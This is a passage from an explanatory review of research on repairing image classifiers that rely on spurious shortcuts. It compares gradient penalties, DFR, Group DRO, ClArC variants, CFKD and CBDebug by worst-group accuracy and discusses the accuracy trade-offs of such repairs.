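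The gradient terms raised the share of the heatmap inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average. But they raised accuracy on test pictures with randomly assigned shortcuts by at most 1.6 points on average, compared with up to 4.8 points for the terms that change the pictures. The main comparisons use the strength of each term that gave the highest accuracy on those same test pictures, so all of these gains, including the 1.6 points, are probably somewhat inflated.

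The researchers then tested the networks on the item alone and the shortcut alone, and compared the accuracies. Sufficiency most reliably shifted the networks towards relying on the item when the shortcut was a square or a strongly correlated background. It was less effective against the tint, which stays on the item when the background is removed.

The heatmaps suggest that the gradient terms changed the gradients more than the decisions. Training used plain gradients, and the improvement carried over to SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which are also built from gradients. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which rerun the network on altered pictures, showed smaller and less consistent improvements. If the networks had stopped using the shortcut, the heatmaps from these three methods should have shown it too.

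In one case, with all four terms combined and a square that matched 95% of the time, the repair raised accuracy on the randomised pictures and moved the heatmaps to the item. But the heatmaps became worse at predicting which pixels would change the network's answer. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanation had moved further towards the item than the behaviour had. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise for it.

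### Five repairs with very little data

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares five ways of repairing a trained classifier. Most of them require knowing which pictures contain the spurious feature.

| Method | What it does | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from every group | Feature labels for the retraining pictures |
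| Group DRO | Retrains with more weight on the groups with the largest errors | Feature labels for all training and validation pictures |
| P-ClArC | Finds the direction in the network's internal values that represents the feature, and removes it | Feature labels for a representative sample |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity along the same direction | The same |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | Adds altered pictures that wrongly change the classifier's answer | A teacher who can judge the true class |

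A group here is a combination of class and feature. The study reports the accuracy on the worst group,

$$\mathrm{WGA} = \min_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big],$$

where $n_g$ is the number of test pictures in group $g$. This measure does not involve an explanation, so a network cannot improve it just by producing nicer heatmaps.

The researchers used five image datasets, four of them in two versions. In the more extreme version, 98% of each class had the same value of the spurious feature. There were only 800 training images and 200 validation images, so each group that contradicted the shortcut had eight images for training and two for validation. The table gives worst-group accuracy, in percent, for the extreme versions and for the unmodified follicle dataset. The first four methods had the true feature labels.

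| Task (spurious feature) | Unrepaired | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Smiling (opacity of a watermark) | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
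| Maturity of ovarian follicles (size) | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest accuracy averaged over the groups on six of the nine datasets. It uses an image generator to alter a picture until the classifier changes its answer. If a teacher still assigns the altered picture to its original class, the picture is added to the training data with that label. In these experiments, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, and the other methods had no such help. Both researchers had worked on CFKD before. On the milder version of the cancer data, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, and the researchers could not find out why.

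RR-ClArC is the closest relative of Ross's penalty. Its extra term is

$$L_{\mathrm{RR}} = \big(\nabla_a[\,m \cdot f(a)\,]\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $a$ stands for the internal values at one layer, $v$ is the direction that represents the feature, and $m$ selects the classes to correct. It improved the average over the groups on eight of the nine datasets. A penalty on gradients can therefore change behaviour. One likely reason it did better than the pixel penalties is that a direction can represent a colour cast, which no outline can separate from the tissue. But somebody has to label pictures with and without the feature to find that direction.

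Delzer and Bender tried to get the labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, but obtained usable ones for only five of the nine datasets, usually after sorting the clusters by hand. In the cancer data, the clusters picked out a black bar on a few pictures instead of the colour cast. In one of the smiling groups, only 20% of the labels were right. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC made the follicle classifier worse, lowering its average over the groups from 72.5% to 68.8%.

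Choosing between repaired versions also depended partly on luck. With two validation pictures in a group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one lucky answer raises the average over four groups by 12.5 points. Methods with many settings were affected most, because trying hundreds of combinations makes it likely that a bad one will classify both pictures correctly.

### Removing concepts and retraining

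A concept bottleneck model seems easier to repair, because its explanation is part of the calculation. It first scores a picture for concepts such as "hooked beak" or "beach", then classifies the picture using only those scores. Deleting "beach" from the list guarantees that the beach score no longer affects the classification.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* tests whether that is enough. Six graduate students in computer science marked the concepts they considered spurious in models that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds or cats from dogs. One type of model describes its concepts in words, and the other shows them as patches of training images. The table gives the worst-group accuracy for different ways of using the students' marks.

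| Repair | Birds, words | Birds, patches | Cats and dogs, words | Cats and dogs, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 71.9 | 84.5 | 52.4 |
| Remove the concepts | 13.9 | 74.4 | 73.9 | 55.0 |
| Remove, then retrain | 33.2 | 72.5 | 84.4 | 53.3 |
| Remove, then retrain with new weights | 55.6 | 74.2 | 87.3 | 56.1 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 | 79.4 | 89.3 | 57.3 |

Removing concepts without retraining made both word-based models worse. They had only 10 to 30 concepts and had relied heavily on the spurious ones, so the remaining concepts were not enough to classify the pictures well. Ordinary retraining on the same biased photographs led the models to use the background again through other concepts. After the students' removals, "water" appeared among the top concepts for waterbirds, and "bamboo" among those for landbirds.

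CBDebug, the method that the paper proposes, also changes the training data. It shuffles the class labels, then trains a small classifier to tell shuffled pairs of label and removed-concept scores from real ones. If $\eta_i$ is the estimated probability that pair $i$ is shuffled, the picture gets the weight

$$u_i = \frac{\eta_i}{1 - \eta_i}.$$

A waterbird in front of grass is rare in the real data but common after shuffling, so CBDebug gives it a large weight. CBDebug also mixes images of the removed concepts, such as bamboo, into pictures that fit the shortcut. It improved all four models, although the results for birds described in words varied widely (a standard deviation of 16 points).

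Pairs of students who reviewed the same patch-based model agreed on 98% of the concepts for birds and 82% for cats and dogs. For concepts in words, they agreed on only 51% and 45%. Retraining still helped, and it helped about as much when the language model GPT-3.5-turbo marked the concepts instead of students, with a worst-group accuracy of 58.3% for birds described in words. The experiment compared ways of using the marks and had no group working without explanations, so it does not measure how much the explanations helped the students.

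### What a successful repair costs

A repair can lower accuracy on ordinary held-out data because the spurious feature predicts the label there. In the earlier bird photographs, 95% show the usual background. Suppose that the bird's shape indicates the right class 90% of the time, and that errors from shape and background are independent. When the two conflict, the background is right about twice as often as the shape ($0.95 \times 0.1$ against $0.05 \times 0.9$), so the most accurate classifier for these data follows the background. It scores 95% on held-out data overall and 0% on birds in front of the wrong background. A repaired classifier that uses only shape scores 90% on both.

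Dembinsky and colleagues found the same trade-off. Several of the repairs that helped on randomised pictures reduced accuracy on pictures where the shortcut still held. In the pneumonia experiment, ActDiff lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.60 even when the view carried no information, so a lost shortcut cannot explain that drop. The method may have discarded useful evidence outside the boxes or made the network harder to train.

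The decisive measure is accuracy, before and after the repair, on pictures where the feature and the label disagree. If a dataset has too few such pictures, researchers can make more, for example by pasting the tag onto pictures of other classes. They should also report accuracy for the other groups, because a classifier that guesses at random between two classes scores about 50% in every group. For hair colour, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, barely above chance, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

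Worst-group accuracy also tests for reliance only on the features used to form the groups. For example, groups based on header words would not have revealed that the newsgroup classifier had switched to posters' names.
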